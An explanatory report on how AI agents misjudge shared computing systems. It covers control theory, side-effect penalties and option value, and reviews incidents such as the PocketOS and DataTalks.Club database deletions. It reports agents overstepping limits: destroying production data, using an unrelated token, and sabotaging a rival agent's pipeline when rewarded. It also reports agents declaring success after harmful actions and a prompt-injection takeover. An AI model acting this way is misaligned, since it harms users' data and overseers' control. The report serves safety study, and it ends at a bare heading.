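# How AI agents misjudge the shared computing systems they act on

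## What an agent sees of a shared system, and what it misses

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It issues a command or an API call (a request to another program's interface), reads the result, and repeats until it judges the task done. Companies and individuals now let agents restart services, clear storage, cancel jobs and change settings on servers and cloud accounts that other people use at the same time. In some of the worst accidents on these systems, the agent ran valid commands that it had permission to run, but it lacked an accurate picture of who owned the resource, what relied on it, whether customers were using it and whether anyone could restore it.

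Such an accident is a context failure, meaning harm that an agent causes because it had wrong or missing information about its surroundings, or did not use the information it had. The remedy depends on the cause. If the agent had no way to find out who owned a database, it needs better records. If it could have found out by running one command but didn't, better records won't help, and it needs something that makes it check. If it already had the owner's name, neither remedy addresses the problem.

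### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a text (the prompt) and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as the command `ls`, which lists the files in a directory. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which can take hundreds of calls for a single user request. The harness also sets which actions need a person's approval. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes settings that range from confirming every action to confirming none.

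All of the model's information about the server comes from its training, the instructions in its prompt, and the output of the commands it has requested. Training supplies general knowledge, such as what a delete command does or how engineers tend to name test databases, but it cannot supply local facts, such as that a particular company's `test` database has held customer orders since March.

The opening prompt adds little about the agent's surroundings. In Codex, according to Bolin, it contains general instructions, the available tools, which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, any standing instructions from the user's files, and a note on the local environment that gives the current directory and the type of command shell. The model learns about other machines within reach, who owns them and what they are for only if someone included this in the instructions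 or the model requests a command that prints it.

An agent can also lose information it once had. A model can take in only a limited amount of text per call, called its context window, and when a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to its programming agent, warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost this way. An agent told at nine in the morning to leave the reporting server alone may no longer have that instruction by noon. Agents lose track of their own actions as well. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that turned a passing request into a permanent background process with no stopping condition, then reported success and moved on.

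### Shared infrastructure and control planes

Programs have had to share machines since the timesharing computers of the 1960s. As *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recounts, operating systems dealt with this by isolating programs from each other. Each running program (a process) gets its own memory, file handles and network ports, and cannot read another's memory. Organisations now share on a larger scale, using clusters, which are groups of machines that software manages as one pool. According to Kubernetes (2021), an open-source project that makes such software, several teams in an organisation typically use the same cluster. They do this to lower costs and simplify administration, according to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* guide, but sharing also weakens security, leads to disputes over fairness, and allows "noisy neighbours" to take more than their share of the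 machine. For the same reasons, two services may keep their data on one storage volume, or several programs may log in with one set of credentials. Shared infrastructure means the servers, clusters, storage, networks and cloud accounts that more than one service, person or agent uses.

Most shared systems have a control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* borrows the distinction between a control plane and a data plane from network routers. The data plane does the daily work, such as running a server or reading a file from storage. The control plane is the administrative interface for creating, inspecting, changing, deleting and listing those resources. More broadly, a control plane is any interface an operator uses to manage many resources at once, including job schedulers, traffic routing and cloud APIs. Unlike a mistake in a file, which stays in that file, a mistake in a routing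 rule affects every service behind it. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents overreached most often on shared control planes.

An agent usually runs with its user's permissions. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code can run any command the user could. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) makes the more general point that all model output runs at a single privilege level, that of the host user. This is mostly harmless on a student's laptop, but an operations engineer's account may reach every database in the company.

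Those rights determine what an agent can do, but not what it should do. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes technical permission, where the platform will not stop an action, from organisational delegation, where someone has assigned the work. Software enforces permission, while delegation depends on process, review and convention. The two diverge because organisations grant permissions by role and seldom revise them, but assign work by task and change it often. For example, a service account on an automated build system can cancel any job in the project, even when the agent's ticket covers only one pipeline. Human engineers face the same gap. If one of them restarts a service that belongs to a different team, and nobody requested it, that counts as an incident although the system allowed the restart.

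### Six questions before a command

For any command that changes or removes something on shared infrastructure, safety turns on the answers to six questions.

1. Which object is this? Names repeat across machines, and people say "the old one" or "the stale config". An action that hits an object other than the one the user meant has a wrong target. An action that is broader or more destructive than the task required is an overscope, even if it included the right object.

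2. Is it live or a trial copy? Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is the copy kept for trials. The two often look alike from the command line. In the PocketOS deletion an agent reportedly at work on a staging task destroyed the company's production database.

3. Who owns it? The system may record which account created an object. That helps little when six programs and two agents share the account.

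4. What depends on it? A dependent is a service, job or person that stops working properly if someone changes or removes the resource. Dependents are hard to find because the object itself seldom lists them: a storage folder carries no register of the programs that read it. They account for much of the blast radius, which is everything that an action can affect if it goes wrong.

5. Is the information current? Between one action and the next, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) observes, an agent ordinarily assumes that nothing has changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give reasons why something may have: copies of a database lag behind the original, other people and programs alter the same resource, and a request can time out after it has already taken effect. In their example an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation, and the snapshot fails validation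 before the agent promotes it. Not every change is dangerous, since a new entry in the audit record leaves the same snapshot perfectly fit for use. The agent's own certainty is a poor guide here. When Zheng and colleagues had small open models propose thousands of such operations, 87% of the proposals came with a stated confidence in the top tenth of the scale, and the confidence told safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as a coin toss.

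6. Can anyone undo it? An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with the means actually at hand, whatever the documentation promises. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four agents to tidy a directory that contained a file named `.env.old`. The name suggests rubbish. The file held the only copy of the production credentials, and three of the four agents deleted it. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before it edits it, but Anthropic's guide says plainly that this protection does not extend to databases, deployments and other remote systems.

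### Three ways an answer can be missing

Some facts are unavailable to the agent because they exist only in a colleague's memory or in a system it cannot reach, or are not recorded anywhere. Ownership is often one of these facts. Each agent in *Agents of Chaos* had a designated owner, but the owner was identified only by a line of text in the prompt, which anyone could imitate. Beyond the prompt and the conversation, the agents had no reliable way to tell the owner from a stranger.

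Agents also miss facts that they could look up but don't. Ji and colleagues saw in their logs that agents given a vague reference inferred a plausible object from what was nearby and acted on it without confirming which one the user meant. Asking the user counts as looking something up, and is often the easiest way to do it.

An agent can also know that a pipeline belongs to another agent and interfere with it anyway. Kanchi set two agents of the same model to prepare separate software releases on one build platform. Each had a written record of which pipeline was its own, and the platform let each cancel the other's jobs. In the harshest condition, the reward depended on beating the other agent, and the prompt listed actions against the rival's pipeline along with their payoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interfered with the rival in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. When the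 prompt did not list those actions, none of the three interfered in any run, although the tool was still available. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, declined the same opportunity in all 100 runs.

The agents that interfered had the assignment in writing, so more information would not have helped them. Written boundaries did work, however, when Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent overstepped in none of the runs where the prompt included this, and in 17.1% of the runs where it didn't. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that agents may respect a written boundary until something in the task rewards crossing it.

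To sort a real accident into one of these classes, an investigator needs a log of what was in the agent's context when it issued the command. If the user gave an instruction at the start and a summary later dropped it, the instruction was no longer in the agent's context when it acted, even though the user remembers typing it.

### One stalled job

In a hypothetical case, a research group shares a cluster, and a user named Ana tells an agent, "My training job has stalled, please stop it." The agent reads the job's log, finds that the job runs a script called `train.py`, and issues a command that ends every process with that name. The agent's account has administrator rights because it also restarts services, so the system allows the command. It ends twelve processes, only one of which is Ana's. The agent confirms that her job is gone and reports success.

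| Question | Where matters stood when the agent ran the command |
|---|---|
| Which object is this? | Unasked. The agent had a script name and treated it as unique. |
| Is it live or a trial copy? | Unasked. One of the twelve was updating a model that customers used. |
| Who owns it? | Unasked. Eleven belonged to Ana's colleagues. |
| What depends on it? | Unasked. Another team was waiting for the output of two of the runs. |
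| Is the information current? | Answered for Ana's job, from a log the agent had just read. Unasked for the rest. |
| Can anyone undo it? | Unasked. Every run lost its work since the last save. |

The agent asked none of the five questions, and one lookup would have been enough. Listing the matching processes with their owners takes a second and would have shown twelve, one of them Ana's. The agent would then have known which process she meant and who owned the others. It could have ended hers by its number, and the questions about live use, dependents and undoing would have applied only to the job its owner had asked to have stopped, not to the other eleven. The command it ran instead was a wrong target for those eleven jobs and also an overscope, since it did include the right one.

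The agent could have looked up who owned each process, but it didn't. If all twelve processes had run unlabelled under one shared account, the list would have shown the same owner twelve times, and no command would have identified Ana's job. The agent would have had to ask her, and if she had gone home, it could not have found out. In another version, the agent might have printed a list with eleven other names on it and ended every process anyway. The damage is the same in all three cases, but requiring agents to list processes first would have prevented it only in the original one.

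### Attacks, rule-breaking and slips

Context failures can happen without an attacker, and ordinary circumstances can cause more trouble than attacks do. In an attack, someone gives the agent a false picture or a harmful instruction, most often by prompt injection, which means planting commands in text that the agent will read. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found in simulated tasks that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 23.5% of runs under everyday pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. Ordinary circumstances and attacks can also combine. Kanchi cites the Cline project, where an agent that sorted incoming bug reports shared its credentials with the system that published releases. An injection took over the agent, and the shared credentials made it possible to publish an unauthorised release of a tool with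 millions of users.

Deliberate rule-breaking is harder to distinguish from a context failure, because in both cases the agent had a fact and did not act on it. They differ in purpose, which logs rarely establish. Kanchi's detector records that an agent changed a resource assigned to another agent, but does not try to determine why. Two of the eight models in that study also gave little evidence of intent, since they returned no text on more than 90% of calls. A more practical test is whether the agent would have acted differently with correct, current information about the system. If not, the remedy has to come from training or narrower permissions.

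In a plain slip, the agent understands the system correctly but issues a faulty command, such as one with a mistyped path. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find the notes and his current syllabus deleted. He recovered them from Dropbox. Claude blamed its own carelessness, but a model's explanation after the event is more generated text and weak evidence of the cause. The published account is consistent with either a slip in writing the command or a mistake about which files Claude was free to remove.

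## The theory of acting on partial knowledge

Engineers studied this kind of accident long before language models existed. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of it. The model describes how the parts of the process relate, their current state, and how that state can change. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while a model for air traffic control needs many. The controller uses the model to choose its actions and feedback to keep the model up to date. According to Leveson, accidents most often happen when the model differs from the process. She supports this claim with individual cases rather than a count of accidents.

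### Harm from a wrong model

In the example of Ana's stalled job, the agent's model contained one process called `train.py`, and the cluster contained twelve.

Pilots have made a similar mistake. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart gave its identifier as R, so the pilot typed R into the flight computer, where R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that fit these events, from the pilot not verifying the new course to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. If an investigator stops at "the pilot typed the wrong letter", the other six problems go uncorrected and could affect the next crew.

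A model of a system can be wrong from the start, or become wrong later because feedback is missing, late or misleading. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and an indicator seemed to confirm that it had, but the indicator showed only that power had reached the valve. A cloud API that returns "success" when it has only accepted a request can mislead an agent in the same way.

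Shared control makes all this harder, because each controller's model must also match what the others are doing. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry by Jacques Leplat, in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in overlap areas, where several groups worked on the same thing, although these were a small part of the total. At one plant, a broken signal between two departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to repair it. The 67% figure can't be assumed to hold for computing, but a cluster administered by six teams and two agents is also an overlap area.

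Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies the theory to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Everyone there believed that the catalyst in the reactor could not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid they used to warm it, as tests had once shown. But the catalyst's composition had since changed, nobody had repeated the tests, and other Shell sites had already had similar incidents. Leveson asks whether the company's safety records lacked this information, whether the designers could have found it but never looked, or whether they knew and thought it didn't apply to their plant. The accident report did not settle which was true. The same three possibilities arise when an agent deletes a database.

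### Penalties for side effects

A controller with a perfect model can still do harm if its goal leaves something out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains too many breakable things to list. A goal that mentions only one aspect of the world gives the rest no value by default, so the robot may accept a large disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

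In practice, the two faults occur together. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) attribute side effects to models that ignore parts of the environment, and consider some incompleteness inevitable in any complex setting.

The obvious general remedy is to penalise change. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state would also resist changes that other people make. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive, and neither is an agent that stops halfway through a database migration.

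Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked out a more careful penalty. At every step the agent receives its task reward minus β times d, where d measures its impact and β sets how heavily impact counts. They define d through reachability, R(x; y), which is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty, called relative reachability, is

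d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its last action, and the sum runs over all possible states x in the set S. The formula averages how much harder the agent's action has made each state to reach, counting any improvement as zero.

The choice of s′ strongly affects how the agent behaves. Krakovna and colleagues tested the alternatives in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds laid out like a board game. When s′ was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, since eating is irreversible. When s′ was the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Neither problem occurred when s′ was the state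 that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed damage, they also simulated what would follow from the present state and from s′ if the agent then did nothing.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals besides its task and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

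PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could expect on extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes over all the extra goals, gains as well as losses. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward, SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty independent of the units, and λ sets the degree of caution. Loosely, λ expresses how far the designers suspect that they have written the wrong reward.

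The extra goals need not resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five changed the agent's behaviour. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner and bumped into a pedestrian. A planning agent with the full penalty got the best outcome in all five gridworlds without being told what counted as a side effect.

Neither penalty, however, helps an agent find out which of many possible changes matters to somebody else. A disk might hold two files, a disposable cache and the only copy of a customer's records. Each file is either present or gone, so the disk has four possible states. Permanently deleting either file makes two of the four unreachable, and undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by importance and learning the weights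 from people, but that requires someone to supply the information about which file matters.

Attainable utility has a related limit, because it measures what the agent itself could still achieve. If none of its extra goals depends on the customer's records, deleting them brings no penalty. Turner and colleagues speculate that extra goals close to the agent's work would help when it sees only part of its surroundings. Their planning agents had perfect models of their gridworlds, and Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect model to predict the results of inaction. An agent on a company's servers has no such model. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), avoiding side effects requires understanding the value of everything in the environment, including things the reward ignores.

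*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) later made the degree of caution adjustable by tuning λ during operation. It also allows other scoring functions in place of the Q-values and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This guarantee is useful for frequent, small errors, but less so when a single error does lasting damage, such as deleting a database.

### The value of waiting

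Economists reached the problem of irreversible choices through land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of a project, and that an efficient policy will then usually restrict it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land and two periods. The owner can develop now or later, development is permanent, and by the second period the owner will know what each choice is worth. Leaving the land alone for now has an additional value:

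option value = E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

B₂(0) and B₂(1) are the second-period benefits of preserving and of developing, and E is the average over everything the owner might learn. In the first term, the owner learns the facts before choosing, while in the second the owner chooses using only the averages. The difference is never negative, whether or not the owner dislikes risk.

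The same calculation applies to deleting a storage volume. Suppose deletion would save 1,000 dollars in fees, 20 of them in the first week, but there is a 0.5% chance that another team also uses the volume and would lose 100,000 dollars. Deleting it today gains an average of 500 dollars, which is the 1,000 saved minus an expected loss of 500. If waiting a week will reveal whether anyone else uses the volume, the agent can then delete it in the 99.5% of cases where nobody does, for an average gain of 975.10 dollars. The option value is 495.10 dollars, and the delay costs 20.

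The OECD describes the value of delay as the value of the information gained by it, so uncertainty and irreversibility do not create this value without an opportunity to learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the owner decides about development. On a server, waiting alone often brings no new information. If an agent waits a week without reading an access log or telling anyone what it plans to delete, it gains nothing for the 20 dollars the delay costs.

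### What a check is worth

Instead of waiting, an agent can usually check whether the volume is shared. Let p be the chance that it is shared, L the loss if the agent deletes a shared volume, and q the fraction of shared volumes that the check detects. The check is worthwhile when it costs less than p × q × L. The table gives the result for a check that costs 5 dollars and detects 80% of shared volumes.

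| | Loss if shared | Expected loss, unchecked | Loss the check avoids | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No working undo | $100,000 | $500 | $400 | $5 |
| Working undo | $500 | $2.50 | $2 | $5 |

If the action can't be undone, the check returns eighty times its cost. If someone can restore the volume for 500 dollars, the check costs twice the most it could save, and the agent may as well go ahead without it. At these odds, a check pays for itself once the loss exceeds 1,250 dollars. Which methods of undoing work on shared systems is a practical question, but those that do work remove the reason for many checks.

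The 80% figure holds only if somebody has recorded the fact where the agent can find it and the agent acts on what it finds. If either condition fails, q is zero and the 5 dollars are wasted. A second check helps only if it uses different information from the first, so rereading the same outdated label catches nothing new.

False alarms raise the cost of the check from 5 dollars to about 10 if it wrongly stops one safe deletion in ten and each stop takes 50 dollars of an engineer's time. That increase is small compared with 400 dollars, but it would matter a great deal for routine deletions with little at stake.

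Small risks also accumulate. An agent with a 0.1% chance of causing an accident on each action looks reliable. An engineer who took ten such actions a month would need more than eight years to take a thousand, but a group of agents might take that many in a day. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a thousand is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A check that catches 80% of the accidents lowers this to 18%. To keep it below 5%, each action would need a risk of roughly one in 20,000.

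Copies of one model are unlikely to make mistakes independently. If they all assume that anything with "old" in its name is rubbish, accidents will come in clusters. The average number of accidents is the same as if the mistakes were independent, and days without accidents are more common, but dozens can happen on a single day.

### The gap between checking and acting

A check tells an agent only what the system was like at that moment. If the system changes before the agent acts, the agent may rely on an outdated result, a weakness security researchers call time-of-check to time-of-use. *Mind the Gap* applied the concept to language-model agents, using 66 realistic user tasks. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of runs with such a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on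 the subject: *Mind the Gap* and one about web pages that change between a browser agent's plan and its click.

The answer to a check becomes less reliable as it ages. Suppose that each day there is a 1% chance that a new service starts to use an idle volume. A minute after a correct check, the chance that the answer is out of date is about seven in a million. After a week it is 6.8%, more than ten times the 0.5% risk that made the check worthwhile. Agents are prone to long gaps between checking and acting because an early reading stays in their context and looks no older than a recent one, and because a request for approval may wait overnight for a reply. Waiting for information therefore makes sense only if the agent checks again at the end of the wait. A short gap still remains, unless the system itself rejects the command when the condition no longer holds.

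### Where the arithmetic fails

The agent doesn't know p, and Zheng and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute. This matters less for the volume without undo, because the 5-dollar check is worth its cost at any risk above one in 16,000. A guess that is wrong by a factor of fifty still leads to the right decision.

A wrong model of the system is more serious than a rough guess. An agent that mistakes the volume for its own scratch space will put the chance of sharing near zero and the loss at a few dollars, and by the formula it will then skip the check. The same mistake makes the deletion dangerous and the check seem pointless. Whoever runs the agent should therefore require the check for certain kinds of action, such as any permanent deletion on a shared account, whatever the agent estimates. Leveson similarly defines risk by how strongly the controls enforce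 the safety limits, not by the probability of failure.

The calculation also assumes that whoever pays for the check would bear the whole loss. Amodei and colleagues observe that the real concern behind side effects is negative externalities, meaning costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose the team running the agent would bear only 1% of the 100,000-dollar loss, and the volume's other users would bear the rest. For that team, the check avoids 4 dollars of expected loss and costs 5, so skipping it is rational, even though each check would save the company an expected 395 dollars. Better estimates would not change the team's decision, so the company would have to require the check or charge the team for the damage.

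## Accidents reported by users

In April 2026 an agent deleted a cloud storage volume, much as in the worked example above, but this one held a company's live database. Nobody had required a check before the deletion. The company's founder described the accident on social media. Most of what the public knows about context failures comes from similar reports in blog posts, forum threads and bug reports, usually written by the person who lost the data. Few of these writers publish the agent's full log, and news articles often repeat their claims without a second source.

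### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a programming tool that runs an agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane described the accident the day after it happened in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, meaning a password or key did not match what a service expected. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a Railway storage volume.

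To do that, it needed an API token, a secret string that lets a program act on behalf of an account. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent the token and the volume's identifier in a single request to Railway's API, which required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the production database. Wiping a Railway volume also wiped its backups, so the backups Crane could see disappeared too, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

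Railway's version of events, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command, the token and the immediate deletion, but contradicts Crane about permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token carries full permissions. Abdelwahab writes that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a user can restrict a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Both men may be partly right. Abdelwahab describes no way to limit a token to managing domains, but a token limited to staging should have made this request fail.

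The accounts also conflict about recovery, mostly because they date from different days. Crane's post, written more than thirty hours after the deletion, describes a company running on a three-month-old copy while Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) also describes PocketOS rebuilding by hand. But Railway kept separate off-site copies in case of disaster and later restored the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane confirmed this on the Sunday. In Good Morning America's coverage (2026), he and Railway's chief executive both say the restoration took thirty minutes. They count from when they got in touch with each other, so this is consistent with the thirty hours in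 Crane's post. Articles that describe the data as permanently lost rely on Crane's first post.

On that Saturday PocketOS still could not undo the deletion, because Crane had no access to the off-site copies and did not know they existed. As far as anyone can tell, the agent had no information about them either. Railway has since added a delay to deletions made through its API.

Accounts also differ on the agent's task. Crane describes the credential mismatch as something the agent ran into, while other published versions say he had assigned the agent to fix it. An agent told to repair credentials has much more reason to go looking for them than an agent with a different task. No one asked the agent to delete anything in either version. Retellings also add details. The Daily WTF says the agent planned to delete the volume and recreate it, but Crane's post mentions no such plan.

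Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had done this, and much of the press coverage centred on its reply, which he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had neither checked whether the two environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. Like Claude's apology for Baude's deleted lecture notes, the reply is generated text, not evidence of why the agent acted as it did. A log could confirm whether the agent looked up the volume or opened the documentation before it acted, but not whether it guessed.

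The reply also cites a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. Crane reads this as an admission that the agent knew the rules and broke them. The quoted rule mentions force-pushes and hard resets, which can overwrite code history, but not storage volumes. A careful engineer would apply it to volumes too, but the quotation shows only that the agent had a related rule.

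If the reply accurately describes what the agent failed to check, the missing fact was available. Railway keeps environments separate, and a token that could delete a volume could presumably also have listed the service using that volume. The extent of the token's permissions was harder to discover, since its owner didn't know it either.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club teaches data engineering online, and its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), is the fullest account of how an agent he was directing destroyed the platform. He managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud resources from a written description. Terraform's state file records the real resources that belong to the description. The command `terraform plan` lists the changes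 needed to make the resources match the description, `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state file.

The accident took about an hour on the evening of 26 February, and its causes go back further.

1. Grigorev was moving another website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service AWS. To save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. His agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two apart.
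2. He had recently changed computers. The state file was still on the old one, although he assumed that it was stored online.
3. He let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. Without a state file, Terraform treated the account as empty and started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled, but some duplicates already existed.
4. He told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those. The agent reported that it had identified them and was deleting them.
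5. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
6. The agent then hit something it could not delete and announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it run.

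The old state file listed the course platform. Terraform deleted its database, network, server cluster and load balancers, which spread traffic between servers.

Fortune (2026) identifies a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. By Grigorev's account, that mistake caused the duplicates but not the deletion. While the state file was missing, Terraform had no record of the live platform, and `terraform destroy` could have removed only the duplicates. The command became dangerous when the agent restored the old file. The agent's reasoning about the command had been sound earlier in the evening, but this change made it out of date.

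Finding this out would have taken little effort. Terraform can print the contents of a state file, and before it destroys anything, it normally lists what it will delete and waits for a person to type "yes". Grigorev mentions an auto-approve command in his timeline, which skips that confirmation.

Grigorev had a chance to stop the agent, and he knew the tool well. He says in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he teaches Terraform. His expertise didn't help because neither he nor the agent had registered that the state file now described something else. A person's approval adds little when it relies on the agent's own understanding of the situation. A list of the resources to be deleted, including a production database, might have helped if it had come with the request for approval.

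He also found that the database's automatic snapshots had been deleted with it. He paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS support found a snapshot that his console did not show and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. He blames himself for delegating the `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` commands, and for relying on backups without ever fully testing that he could restore them.

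The table applies the six questions to both accidents. Where the agent's own knowledge is uncertain, it gives what the published accounts support.

| Question | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| Which object is this? | The agent had the volume's identifier but apparently not its role. Available, not looked up. | The agent meant the duplicates, and the state file listed the platform. Available, not looked up. |
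| Is it live or a trial copy? | Live. The agent was working in staging and apparently assumed the volume belonged there. | Live. The file covered a platform in daily use. |
| Who owns it? | PocketOS, though the token served another purpose. | Grigorev, who owned both projects. |
| What depends on it? | Rental firms, on a Saturday morning. No sign of a lookup. | Course participants, some of them in the final modules. No sign of a lookup. |
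| Is the information current? | Unknown. | No. The state file had changed since the agent identified the duplicates. |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not the customer. The documentation warned that the backups would go too. | Not the customer. Grigorev had expected the snapshots to survive. |

Each victim owned everything the agent destroyed. The sharing was within one account, between a trial system and a live one or between two projects. Both men were lucky to get their data back, because it came from copies that the provider held and the customer could not see.

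### Trial systems joined to live ones

An agent can also reach live data through a test system that somebody has connected to that data. Prisma, which makes database management tools, reports that a user asked for one new field in a database and lost 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production and the tool did not check. Prisma's own error messages had made such accidents easier. When a warning stopped a command running unattended, the message named the option that would override the warning. An agent trying to get the command to finish can mistake such a message for its next instruction. Prisma sells products to people who worry about these accidents, but this account describes a weakness in its own tool.

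Newer models have made the same kind of mistake. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for the test database and destroyed it. The title quotes the agent's message to the developer: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups restored only part of the data.

A case from October 2026 shows that an agent can delete the wrong files even when it targets the right folder. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) retells a developer's post on Reddit. He had given Claude Code eleven repair tasks on tools for analysing historical stock-option data, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment called "mirror", a copy in which he could test changes without touching the originals. The agent began by clearing out the old copy.

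But 614 folders in the mirror were junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the developer's working files. The deletion followed them and removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Some 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, and 48,218 were live work. The deletion also damaged git's store of old versions. Git's index still listed thousands of file names, but much of the content needed to restore the files was gone, and the developer had no remote copy.

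The agent had identified the folder correctly and knew that it was a trial copy, but it did not know whether everything inside the folder was also part of that copy. Windows marks junctions in a directory listing, so the agent could have looked this up too. Asking the user "shall I delete the old mirror?" would probably not have helped, since the honest answer was yes.

### Instructions that did not stop the agent

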